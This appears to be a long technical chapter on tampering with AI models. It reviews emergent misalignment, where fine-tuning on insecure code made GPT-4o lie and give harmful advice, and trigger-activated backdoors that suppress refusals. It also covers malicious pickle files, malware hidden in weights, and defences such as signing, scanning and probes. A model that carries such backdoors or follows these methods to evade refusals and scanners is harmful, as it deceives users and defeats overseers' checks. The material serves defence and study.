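The person who chooses the fine-tuning examples doesn't fully control what the model learns from them. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for Python code and received code with an undisclosed security vulnerability. The users hadn't asked for insecure code. Afterwards the model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. On eight selected questions, such as how to make a quick buck, about 20% of its answers showed harmful intentions or values (were "misaligned"), while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

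Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither caused broad misalignment in the original tests. The second control is more informative because its answers were identical to those that had caused the problem. Betley and colleagues proposed that writing insecure code for a class doesn't imply bad intentions, whereas secretly giving it to someone who wanted working software suggests malice.

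In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI repeated the experiment in other fields. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, using 6,000 examples for each subject. Every set of bad advice caused broad misalignment, and the matching sets of good advice did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to get money quickly. Subtly wrong advice, which a reviewer is less likely to notice, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

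The OpenAI researchers then examined the models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal numbers into patterns that people can try to interpret. One pattern, which they named the "toxic persona", became more active in all the misaligned models. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's calculations made that model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour. They concluded that the model had already learned to represent such characters in pre-training, and that training on bad advice of any kind makes it more likely to act like one. Because adding and subtracting the pattern changed behaviour as predicted, this is better evidence than a correlation alone. It does not explain why some questions bring out the character and others don't. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the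 effect is broad but uneven, and that the model's internal state before fine-tuning partly predicts which questions will get bad answers afterwards.

Later work has reproduced the effect in other models, though not all. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models had lower alignment scores after training on insecure code. The Qwen models were changed only through rank-32 adapters, which add 1.6% to the number of parameters in a matrix of the size used above. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) confirmed the original finding for GPT-4o, where the largest increase was 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception. It also cites a study that found no emergent misalignment from insecure code in Qwen3-32B. The rates in these studies are hard to compare because they depend on the questions and on the model that grades the answers.

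A small amount of good data appears to undo the damage. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues suppressed the misalignment completely with about 200 harmless examples. But Dubiński and colleagues found that such repairs can hide the behaviour instead of removing it. They trained models on insecure code mixed with helpful conversations, and asked the usual questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text:

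| Share of insecure code | Model | Misaligned answers with the formatting instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | 22.3% | Below 0.4% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | 31.2% | Below 2.1% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | 25.0% | Below 0.4% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | Below 2.1% |

In effect, the models had acquired an unintended backdoor, triggered by anything that resembled the training data. A model trained on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, gave no misaligned answers when users said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when they said they were bored on a fishing trip. Even the control dataset, which contained legitimate requests for insecure code, caused more misalignment than it had seemed to. GPT-4.1 trained on that dataset gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a similar remark about preparing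 a class, although GPT-4o almost never did.

Training on good examples after the bad ones worked better than mixing the two. After 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o's rate with the formatting instruction was down to 0.41%, still above the unaltered model's rate of zero.

Programmers rarely face this kind of spread. If someone adds a vulnerable function to a program, a colleague can search for every place that calls it and list the features at risk. The search may miss some, since parts of a program can interact unexpectedly, but a flaw in the login page does not change the advice on the help page. A model has no comparable list of the behaviors that a piece of training affects. Whoever reviews a fine-tuning dataset has to check whether each answer is acceptable and also consider what the examples might suggest about the character of the assistant that wrote them.

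Training data can change how a model behaves even when no single answer in it would alarm a reviewer. Dubiński and colleagues, for example, describe a dataset of 90 answers to personal questions that all match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 examples shared a distinctive format and were mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. After training on all of them, GPT-4.1 normally said it was ChatGPT, but when a prompt used the distinctive format, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time.

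### Weakened safeguards

Trained refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else, so fine-tuning can weaken them unintentionally. Suppose a security company fine-tunes the refusal model to answer its staff's legitimate questions about malware. The model classifies these questions as harmful, so x1 is 1, and the company's examples set the target to −1. Over four examples, w1 falls from 2 to 1.6, 1.28, 1.02 and 0.82. A harmful request now scores 0.82 − 1 = −0.18, and the model no longer refuses anything. The company wanted an exception only for its own staff, but changing w1 changes the score of every request classified as harmful.

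Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning large models on ordinary, harmless datasets also made them more willing to comply with dangerous requests, though less so than fine-tuning on harmful examples. One likely reason is that ordinary datasets consist almost entirely of requests followed by helpful answers, so the training rewards compliance and almost never refusal. Someone who wants to remove the safeguards can choose examples for that purpose, and if the model is open-weight, no provider can stop them.

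## Code and hidden data inside model files

Poisoned data, fine-tuning and edits to stored weights all change the numbers that decide a model's answers. A tampered model file can also run a program on the computer that loads it, specify different calculations for the same weights, or carry malware in parts of the numbers that hardly affect the answers. People often call any such model malicious or backdoored, but a defence against one kind of tampering may do nothing about the others.

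### Why loading a pickle file can run code

To save a model, a program has to turn objects in the computer's memory into a string of bytes, and loading reverses the process. Python's built-in tool for this is called pickle. As Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, explain, a pickle file holds a list of instructions, which a small virtual machine inside Python carries out to rebuild the object. In simplified form, a pickle file of the refusal model might contain these:

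1. Put 2 on the stack, a temporary pile of values.
2. Put 0 on the stack.
3. Put −1 on the stack.
4. Combine the three numbers into a list.
5. Stop and return the list.

Most Python objects are more complicated than a list of three numbers. To rebuild an object from an AI library, pickle may have to import a function from that library by name and call it. The instructions for doing this work for almost any function on the computer, including those that run operating-system commands. An attacker can add a call to one of these before step 5. Loading the file then runs the attacker's command but still returns 2, 0 and −1, and the model refuses exactly the same requests as before.

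Security researchers have warned since 2011 that pickle files can run arbitrary code, and Hugging Face gives its users the same warning. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes malicious files on the Hugging Face hub that ran system commands when someone loaded them.

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 as an alternative to pickle. A safetensors file lists the name, number format and shape of each grid of weights, followed by the numbers. It has no instruction for calling a function, so the loader has nothing to execute. Developers lose pickle's ability to save almost any Python object, and they have to supply the model's architecture in separate code.

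Another option is to keep pickle but restrict which functions a file may call. PyTorch, the main framework for developing models, has done this by default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories (pages where people publish a model's files) that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that PyTorch's restricted loader doesn't allow. Some libraries switch off the restriction to load their models, which exposes their users. PickleBall instead works out from each library's code which functions its models need, and allows only those. In a test, it blocked all 84 malicious models but also failed to load about a fifth of the 252 harmless ones.

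Other formats besides pickle have this problem. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* describes a flaw in the Keras framework that let model files run code through custom layers despite Keras's security features.

### How many pickle files remain

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower share for newer repositories. Of the 10,023 it covers, all created between July 2025 and June 2026 and with more than 1,000 downloads a month, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle files, 9,544 in total.

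The drop from 44.9% to 9.3% overstates the change, because Kellas and colleagues included older repositories and relied on file extensions alone. It still suggests that most new models use formats other than pickle. However, older pickle files are still widely used, and developers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle version in the same repository.

### Counting the malicious ones

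Estimates of how many models on the hub are dangerous differ by a factor of about 100, mainly because people count different things. Protect AI, a security company that scans Hugging Face's public files, flags any code execution as a risk because attackers can make harmful code look harmless. JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) counts only models with live malicious payloads, such as programs that steal login details or give an attacker remote control of the computer. Qin and colleagues manually checked the files that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe.

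| Source | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Up to 1 April 2025 | Models with any unsafe or suspicious feature | 51,700, from scans of 1.41 million repositories |
| JFrog | 2025 | Models with live malicious payloads | 495, in a year with 1.4 million new models |
| Qin and colleagues | Repositories created July 2025 to June 2026 | Pickle files labelled "unsafe" in popular repositories | 21 labelled, none malicious |

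JFrog's figure amounts to about one malicious model for every 2,800 new ones. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* says the company's software automatically scans models uploaded to Hugging Face, but the analysis behind the total is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check it. Both JFrog and Protect AI sell scanners and benefit if customers consider the danger serious.

Most of the 21 files that Qin and colleagues cleared were image models whose library calls a general-purpose Python function that attackers also use. They also inspected 685 pickle files that had no valid scan result and found nothing malicious. They didn't inspect the 2,998 files labelled "caution" or the 5,840 labelled "safe", so they can't rule out malicious files in popular repositories.

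False alarms are a serious problem for scanners. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of the 697 harmless files it could scan, or 25.4%. If 9.3% of the 1.4 million new models in 2025 used pickle, or about 130,000 models, PickleScan would wrongly flag about 33,000 at that rate. Anyone looking for JFrog's 495 among so many false alarms would soon stop taking the warnings seriously. JFrog sees the same problem and advertises that the scanner it sells eliminates 96% of the false alarms on the hub.

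Scanners also miss attacks. In CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, the researcher Zanki criticises PickleScan for relying on a list of dangerous functions, because such a list can't keep up as threats change. Qin and colleagues tested three scanners on seven files that packaged pickle instructions in unusual ways. None of the scanners could read any of the files, although an AI framework would have loaded them.

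DITTO, the scanner Qin and colleagues built, simulates the instructions without running the risky ones and uses a language model to judge what each suspicious call is for. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. At that rate, scanning the 130,000 models would produce about 900 false alarms. However, the researchers assembled the test themselves and included a type of attack they had discovered while designing the scanner, so new attacks by other people would be a harder test.

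### Changing the calculations but not the weights

Some formats, such as ONNX, store the weights together with a computation graph, which lists every calculation in the model in order. This makes it easy to move a model between programs, but it also lets an attacker with access to the file change the model's behaviour by changing its architecture.

The refusal model's graph computes s = 2·x1 + 0·x2 − 1. Suppose an attacker adds one more step, which uses x2, the input for the trigger word:

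s′ = s − 2·x2

With the new step, a harmful request that contains the word scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the model answers it. All four kinds of request get the same scores as when the attacker changed the weight on x2 to −2. But the three weights are still 2, 0 and −1, because the attacker put the 2 in the new step as a constant.

In *ShadowLogic* (November 2025), Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring demonstrated such a backdoor in two language models, Microsoft's Phi-3 mini and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. They relied on an earlier finding that a model's refusals depend largely on a single pattern in its internal numbers. They found the pattern by comparing the models' internal numbers for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They then added steps to the graph that checked the prompt for a trigger word and, if it was there, used the pattern to suppress refusals. They disguised the check as an ordinary calculation.

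The original models complied with none of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. With the backdoor, Phi-3 complied with 62% of them and Llama with 70%. Answers took 1.2% longer, or about 5 milliseconds, which nobody would notice. Schulz and colleagues write that ordinary answers looked the same as before, but they give no benchmark scores. Those scores would help someone decide whether to trust a model, since even a slight loss of quality could reveal the change.

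A check that hashes only the weights gives the same result before and after this attack. Schulz and colleagues therefore recommend signing the whole model, including the graph. Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor, because it adjusts weights and leaves the added steps in place. They didn't test this on language models, but they cite an experiment in which a graph backdoor in an image network survived further training.

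Graph edits are easier to inspect than edits to weights, because the graph is far shorter than the list of weights and each step in it has a defined meaning. A defender with a trusted copy of the original can compare the two graphs and see any added steps, much as a programmer reads a diff of source code. Without a trusted copy, the defender has to recognise a disguised step among many legitimate ones. Protect AI says its scanner looks for such backdoors in ONNX and TensorFlow files.

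### Hiding data in the weights

Weights can also carry data unrelated to the model. The lowest bits of a weight barely affect its value, as the earlier table of bit flips showed. In the 32-bit format FP32, flipping the lowest bit of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006. An attacker can replace that bit in many weights with the bits of another file. For instance, the letter A is 01000001 in the usual text encoding, so it fits into the lowest bits of eight weights.

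The room this provides is

capacity = number of weights × bits used per weight

A model with 7 billion weights can hold 875 megabytes of hidden data at one bit per weight, which is far more than most malware needs. The file doesn't grow, because the hidden bits replace existing ones. In an earlier demonstration called EvilModel, researchers hid 36.9 megabytes of malware in AlexNet, an image network, with little loss of accuracy.

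In *GrayShield* (October 2026), Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues measured how well a defender can remove such data. They hid two real pieces of malware, a 134-kilobyte script and a program of about 9 megabytes, in two language models and two image models. Hiding malware in up to 16 of each weight's 23 fraction bits had no noticeable effect on accuracy, and the largest loss from using more bits was 0.78%. At 19 bits per weight, the larger program fits into fewer than 4 million weights, a small part of any of these models, which may help explain why accuracy fell so little.

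GrayShield overwrites the lowest 19 fraction bits of the main weights with a pattern that doesn't depend on their previous values. This changes a weight by at most about 6%. Before cleaning, the attacker could recover nearly every hidden bit. Afterwards, the attacker got about 50% of the bits right, which is no better than guessing. Storing several copies of the malware or adding error-correcting codes didn't improve this result, because no code can restore completely overwritten information.

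The cleaning took 54 milliseconds per model and changed accuracy by less than 1%. Rounding the weights to 8-bit integers and back removed the hidden data about as well, though it took 882 milliseconds. Developers who round their models to save memory may therefore destroy hidden data without knowing it was there. Adding random noise was much less reliable because it left some of the hidden bits unchanged.

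These results apply to FP32 models with roughly 100 million weights. Large language models usually store their weights in 16 bits, with only 7 or 10 fraction bits, so a defender can't overwrite 19 of them. Foundjem and colleagues haven't tested those formats. Their guarantee also covers only the bits that GrayShield overwrites, and an attacker could hide data in higher bits, though this would reduce the model's accuracy more. Cleaning changes the file's hash, so a user should check the file against its creator's hash before cleaning.

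A payload hidden this way does nothing by itself, because running the model only multiplies and adds the numbers. Another program has to read the right bits, reassemble the payload and run it. That program could be malware already on the computer, or code in a pickle file that runs when someone loads the model. Hiding a payload in weights can therefore help an attacker who already has access to a computer bring in a large program without a virus scanner recognising it, but it doesn't provide that access.

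### What a safe format stops

Of these threats, safetensors fully stops only code that runs when someone loads the weight file. The file contains no graph to tamper with, but the architecture still has to be defined elsewhere. If a repository supplies its own code for it, that code can contain the same backdoor or run malware. Verma and Patel note in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* that attackers can also put malicious scripts next to legitimate weights in the containers that people use to distribute models. Safetensors doesn't stop hidden data at all, because it preserves every bit of every weight.

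For the same reason, it preserves any behaviour that training or editing has put into the weights. The backdoored refusal model, with the weights 2, −2 and −1, makes a valid safetensors file. A pickle scanner would find no suspicious function call, and the graph would match the original. Overwriting the low bits wouldn't help either. After GrayShield's treatment, the −2 would lie between −2 and −2.125, and the other two weights would change by similarly small amounts. A harmful request with the trigger word would still score below zero, so the model would still answer it. When a hub labels such a file "safe", a scanner has found no dangerous code in it but hasn't tested how the model will behave.

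## How to tell whether a model has been altered

A defender who has a trusted copy of a model can find out within minutes whether another copy differs from it by even one bit. Without one, the defender has to examine the model's behaviour or weights, and every known method of doing so misses some backdoors. Having a trusted copy, or at least a trusted record of one, is therefore worth considerable effort.

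### Hashing and signing a model

The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. Nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The refusal model with weights 2, 0 and −1 and its backdoored version with weights 2, −2 and −1 behave alike on three of the four kinds of request, but their hashes are very different.

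A large model consists of many files, including several for the weights and others for the tokenizer and settings. Signing and checking it takes five steps:

1. The creator computes the hash of every file.
2. The creator writes the file names and hashes into a list.
3. The creator signs the list with a private key, which produces a small signature file.
4. The user checks with the matching public key that the signature belongs to this list and this signer.
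5. The user recomputes the hash of each downloaded file and compares it with the list.

The signature matters because a hash is only as trustworthy as its source. An attacker who can replace the weights on a model hub can often replace the hash published beside them too, but cannot sign the new list of hashes without the creator's private key. RAND lists hashes and digital signatures among its controls for model weights and advises owners to repeat the checks regularly.

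Private keys are tedious to manage, and people lose or leak them. Hugging Face lets uploaders sign models with GPG keys, but Chaudhuri and colleagues report that few do, probably because of the work of managing keys and because signing slows uploads. Sigstore, a set of free signing tools and services, avoids long-lived keys. The creator logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties this identity to the signature. It also records the signature in a public log, where a company can look for signatures that someone else has made in its name.

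In April 2025, Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released the first stable version of a library for signing models. They released it through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The library can sign a whole folder of files of any size, using Sigstore or ordinary keys. Google recommends checking the signature whenever someone uploads a model to a hub, selects it for an application, or uses it as the starting point for further training.

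OpenSSF's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* (2025) explains that hubs often offer the same model in several formats, so the library also lets users verify only the files they need. However, a user who verifies the weights but not the computation graph would miss a backdoor in the graph.

Signing is available but far from routine. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Google's Kaggle hub that automatically signs models under the uploader's account, and names NVIDIA's NGC as another hub that has adopted the specification. Hugging Face is much larger, with more than 2 million models. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (April 2026) reported that many repositories still gave limited cryptographic assurance of where a model came from or how it had been modified. As long as most legitimate models are unsigned, an attacker can leave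 out the signature without raising suspicion.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that the files are identical to the ones the signer approved, but not that the model was free of tampering before it was signed. The creator's signature is still valid if someone had already poisoned the training data or altered the weights. Google says the guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

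The user also has to know which signer to expect. According to Google, signatures would make attacks like PoisonGPT detectable, because the altered model would either fail verification or be traceable to the attacker. Traceability helps investigators more than victims. Whoever ran the fake account EleuterAI could have signed the upload, and a user who misread the name on the web page could also have misread it in the signature. To protect against lookalike accounts, the software must already have the correct signer's identity and reject all others.

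Provenance records document how a model was made. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a specification for signed records of how software was built. For a model, such a record would name the training code, the datasets and any earlier model the developers started from. The training platform produces the record, which makes it harder for one employee to falsify. These records help an owner trace the models affected by a poisoned dataset, but someone must first discover the poisoning.

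SLSA is also less mature for models than for ordinary software. Google's early tools offered experimental SLSA support for smaller models, and existing build platforms were a simple option only when training didn't need specialised chips. In September 2025, OpenSSF still listed provenance across a model's whole lifecycle as an emerging effort.

When nobody kept records, comparing weights can partly reconstruct a model's ancestry. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit first compares two models' architectures. If the result is inconclusive, it compares properties of the weights, such as the geometric relations between the numbers that represent different words. According to Help Net Security, these relations are unique to a training run and survive fine-tuning, so they can help expose a copied model that someone claims to have trained from scratch. But a backdoored fine-tune would also match the clean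 model it was built from, so a match doesn't rule out tampering.

### Why training has no hash to check against

An outsider usually can't check a model by repeating its training and comparing hashes, because training rarely produces the same file twice. The program usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. The chips also round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A difference this small in one weight is enough to change the file's hash.

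Two honest training runs can end with very different weights, so a check loose enough to accept both would leave plenty of room for a backdoor. The creator can hash each checkpoint as soon as the program saves it, which makes later changes detectable, but there is no hash in advance for what the training should have produced.

### Checking a model while it runs

A user normally checks the hash before loading the weights into memory, so the check misses later changes, such as bit flips. PARDEF, a defence that Duan and colleagues propose, stores weights in an error-correcting code that can detect or repair some changes to the file, but it doesn't cover changes in memory either.

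A server could instead hash the weights in memory at intervals. Hourly checks could leave an altered model in use for up to an hour, and more frequent checks would use more computing time. OpenSSF's 2025 talk describes early work on computing the hashes faster by running them on the graphics processor.

Customers who use a model through an interface have no file to hash, but attestation might help them. Trusted hardware measures the software and data on the server and signs the result, which the customer compares with a published value. The customer has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, but no longer has to take the operator's word for which model is running. For large language models, OpenSSF described combining such hardware with GPU hashing, but this was still a proof of concept in September 2025.

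### Whether direct edits are easy to spot

Banerjee and Aarne rank direct changes to weights as a lower priority than poisoned data because they consider such changes relatively easy to detect. Their examples are pruning, which leaves obvious zeros among the weights, and added noise, which sharply raises the model's loss. Developers routinely save checkpoints and log the loss for each one, so a sudden rise would stand out. Banerjee and Aarne are still concerned about swaps of whole models.

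Both of their examples damage the model's overall performance, which someone planting a backdoor tries to avoid. The six-weight edit to the digit classifier left clean accuracy unchanged, so a loss curve based on ordinary pictures would hardly have changed. The edit to Qwen reduced accuracy so little that a developer could easily attribute the drop to chance. Only the edit to ResNet-18 might have made a developer suspicious.

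A model's hash changes whether an attacker prunes the model, edits six weights or replaces the whole file, so comparing it with the hash of a reference copy detects all three. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed checkpoints against swaps, and the same signatures would expose a targeted edit. Their advice is sound, but their ranking of the two attacks is not, because a targeted edit is in effect a swap in which the two models differ by a handful of numbers. How easily a defender can detect it depends on whether a trusted reference exists.

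Once a hash fails to match, a small edit is easier to investigate than a swapped model. Subtracting one file from the other leaves only six nonzero numbers, whereas two separately trained models differ almost everywhere. In Banerjee and Aarne's favour, researchers have shown such clean edits only in models far smaller than the leading ones their paper discusses.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

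Often a defender has a trusted copy of the base model but needs to check a fine-tuned version that somebody else made. The hashes will differ even if the fine-tuning was honest, so the defender has to find out whether the changes include anything they shouldn't.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to identify a backdoor's trigger from the changes fine-tuning made to a model's weights, without running the model. The test models answered questions about capital cities, but when the trigger was present, they agreed with whatever wrong answer the user had suggested. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. If a model has been trained to respond to a certain token, the difference should act unusually strongly on that token in the early layers.

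The raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the training data. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each score with those from a few clean fine-tunes of the same base:

standard score = (suspect's score − clean average) / clean standard deviation

Suppose one token scores 22 in the suspect model, and clean models average 20 with a standard deviation of 5, so its standard score is 0.4. Another token scores 9, but clean models average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, so its standard score is 4. The second token is the suspicious one, although its raw score is lower.

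The method identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. In a separate test on six clean models trained with a different recipe, the original method raised two false alarms, while a version that adjusts for the overall size of the changes raised none.

Khilar also built attacks on the method. Leaving the early layers unchanged during training helped the attacker little, and the method still succeeded on 12 of 14 models. Adding the detection score to the training loss to keep the score low defeated the method on all eight models tried. The backdoor in those models still worked every time, and clean accuracy stayed the same. The method is thus promising against attackers who don't know about it, in models of up to about a billion weights and on an artificial task.

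It also doesn't show how to repair a model. Khilar restored the base values of all the weights that the method reads, but the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

Other researchers have trained classifiers to recognise poisoned adapters from their weights. Khilar cites results in which clean and poisoned adapters were separated perfectly for models with 1.5 billion weights, but the AUROC fell to 0.65 at 7 billion. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random bad case a higher score than a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One of these classifiers needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for calibration, and few defenders have that many.

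### Searching for a trigger by testing

Without any reference, the simplest approach is to use the model and see whether it misbehaves. Suppose a trigger appears in one prompt in a billion and a tester sends a million random prompts. Each prompt misses the trigger with probability 1 − 10⁻⁹, so the probability of finding it at least once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁶) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

A tester would need about 3 billion prompts, or 95 years at one per second, for a 95% chance of hitting a trigger that appears in one prompt in a billion. Many triggers would be rarer still. If the trigger is one of the 125 trillion possible sequences of three tokens, a million random three-token prompts have about 8 chances in a billion of including it. The tester also has to recognise the bad behaviour, which is harder when it is a subtle vulnerability in otherwise good code than when it is gibberish.

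Testers can improve on random prompts by using what the model has learned. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) compares repeating the same prompt with feeding each answer back to the model as its next input. Neither method needs access to the weights.

Access to the weights makes more thorough searches possible. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models. Language models memorise some of their training data, so the scanner tries to make a suspect model reproduce the poisoned examples. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it then looks for recurring pieces of text and ranks them as possible triggers by their effect on the model's outputs and attention.

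| Method | Access needed | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating one prompt | Questions only | 0.83% of rounds | 0 in 1,200 rounds on clean models |
| Feeding answers back | Questions only | 2.16% of rounds | 2 in 1,185 rounds on clean models (0.17%) |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (87.8%) | 0 of 13 clean models |

If rounds were independent and every model had the average detection rate of 2.16% per round, 100 rounds would find a trigger 89% of the time. They would also produce at least one false alarm on about 15% of clean models. But detection rates vary between models, and on one of the six tested, neither way of prompting found anything.

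Microsoft's result is the strongest of the three, though 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner with a 10% false-alarm rate would still raise no alarms in 13 clean models about 25% of the time. On a hub with 2 million models, even a 1% rate would produce about 20,000 false alarms. The scanner was also somewhat less reliable when the backdoor made a model write insecure code instead of a fixed text, finding a working trigger in most but not all of six such models.

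The scanner depends on the trigger being a particular piece of text the model has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this premise on a backdoor triggered by obsessive interest in a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and even that would not have triggered it. The test used plain sampling, not the full scanner, which tries 510 ways of generating text, but the scanner would also have no fixed phrase to recover when a trigger is defined by meaning.

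Detection methods look less effective in competitions than in their developers' own tests. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, where entrants had to recover planted triggers from language models, gradient-based search methods had a recall of about 0.16. According to Khilar, the organisers found this comparable to sampling sentences at random.

### Watching for the moment a backdoor activates

A defender who cannot find the trigger may still notice when someone uses it. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers and raises an alarm if the sum passes a threshold. In controlled experiments on sleeper-agent models, probes detected with an AUROC above 99% when the model was about to misbehave. Some of them worked without any training examples that contained the trigger.

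Results are weaker for less obvious triggers. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports an AUROC above 0.94 for all the methods it compares on a simple, well-learned trigger, but methods that rely on the model's internal numbers did worse on a trigger that depended on context. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that patterns found by sparse autoencoders separated prompts with and without a trigger almost perfectly, but the researchers had planted the trigger themselves and knew what to look for. Suppressing a pattern that detected the trigger also didn't necessarily stop the behaviour.

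Some servers already run a second model that can help detect a backdoor. To speed up generation, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. *SpecGuard* (2026) treats a drop in the share of accepted guesses as a sign of a backdoor, because a clean draft model won't predict the backdoored answer. In the main experiments, the method missed at most 0.3% of queries containing the trigger. False alarms came mostly from short, harmless answers. If the draft model has the same backdoor, the two models agree and the signal can disappear, so the draft model must also come from a trusted source.

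A probe can score well in these experiments and still raise mostly false alarms in use. Suppose a chatbot answers a million requests a day and one of them contains the trigger. A probe that catches 99% of triggered requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. An operator could still use it to send flagged requests to a second check, or to block only dangerous actions. The probe also can't detect a backdoor until somebody activates it, so it is a poor way to decide whether to accept a model.

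### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

These detectors have failed against some backdoors but may improve. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no efficient detector can exist for some backdoors, provided certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that decides on loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by making a slight change, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount.

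"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a way to alter any classifier using digital signatures. The altered model checks whether small details of the input contain a valid signature, and changes its answer if they do. Only whoever altered the model can produce these signatures. Even someone who could query both the original and the altered model as often as they liked would have no practical way to find a single input on which the two differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. The proof covers testers who see only inputs and outputs, so an inspector with the weights might still notice the part that checks signatures.

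The other main result covers inspectors who have the weights and the training data, but only for a much narrower class of models, in which the inner weights are random and training adjusts only the others. The attacker uses the original training program and data and tampers only with the random numbers, choosing ones that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors or, in a second version of the attack, Sparse PCA. Nobody knows an efficient method for solving either problem.

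Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an expert attacker can build some backdoors that nobody can detect. Their conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard assumptions is too broad, because the backdoors people actually plant may not be of this kind. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that their result for inspectors who have the weights applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies backdoors in deeper networks that even an inspector with unlimited computing power cannot detect. Another construction extends to language models, but it depends on indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic tool that is still impractical.

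A trusted reference doesn't help the bank, because the company that trained the model is the attacker. No clean copy exists, and the company's signature on the backdoored file is genuine. The bank could supply the random numbers used in training, or require proof that the company drew them fairly and followed the agreed training program. Goldwasser and colleagues say that such proofs take considerably more work than the training alone and are better suited to a company that only provides computing power than to one that also designs the model. Further training by the bank may not remove the backdoor, since the signature-based kind can survive it.

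Attackers who can only poison the training data have a harder time hiding a backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors in which a secret rule decides which inputs are triggers and affects training only through the labels on the examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can run the same training and learn any rule the attacker's model can learn, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn this way is also too hard for the attacker's model. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, an easily learned rule worked for the attacker, and the defender could recover it. With a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

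The proof assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which someone examining an unfamiliar model lacks. It is therefore more useful after an incident, when logs contain some triggers and the defender wants to block new ones that follow the same rule. It also does not cover attackers who write to the weights directly or control the random numbers used in training.

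## What model creators have to protect against

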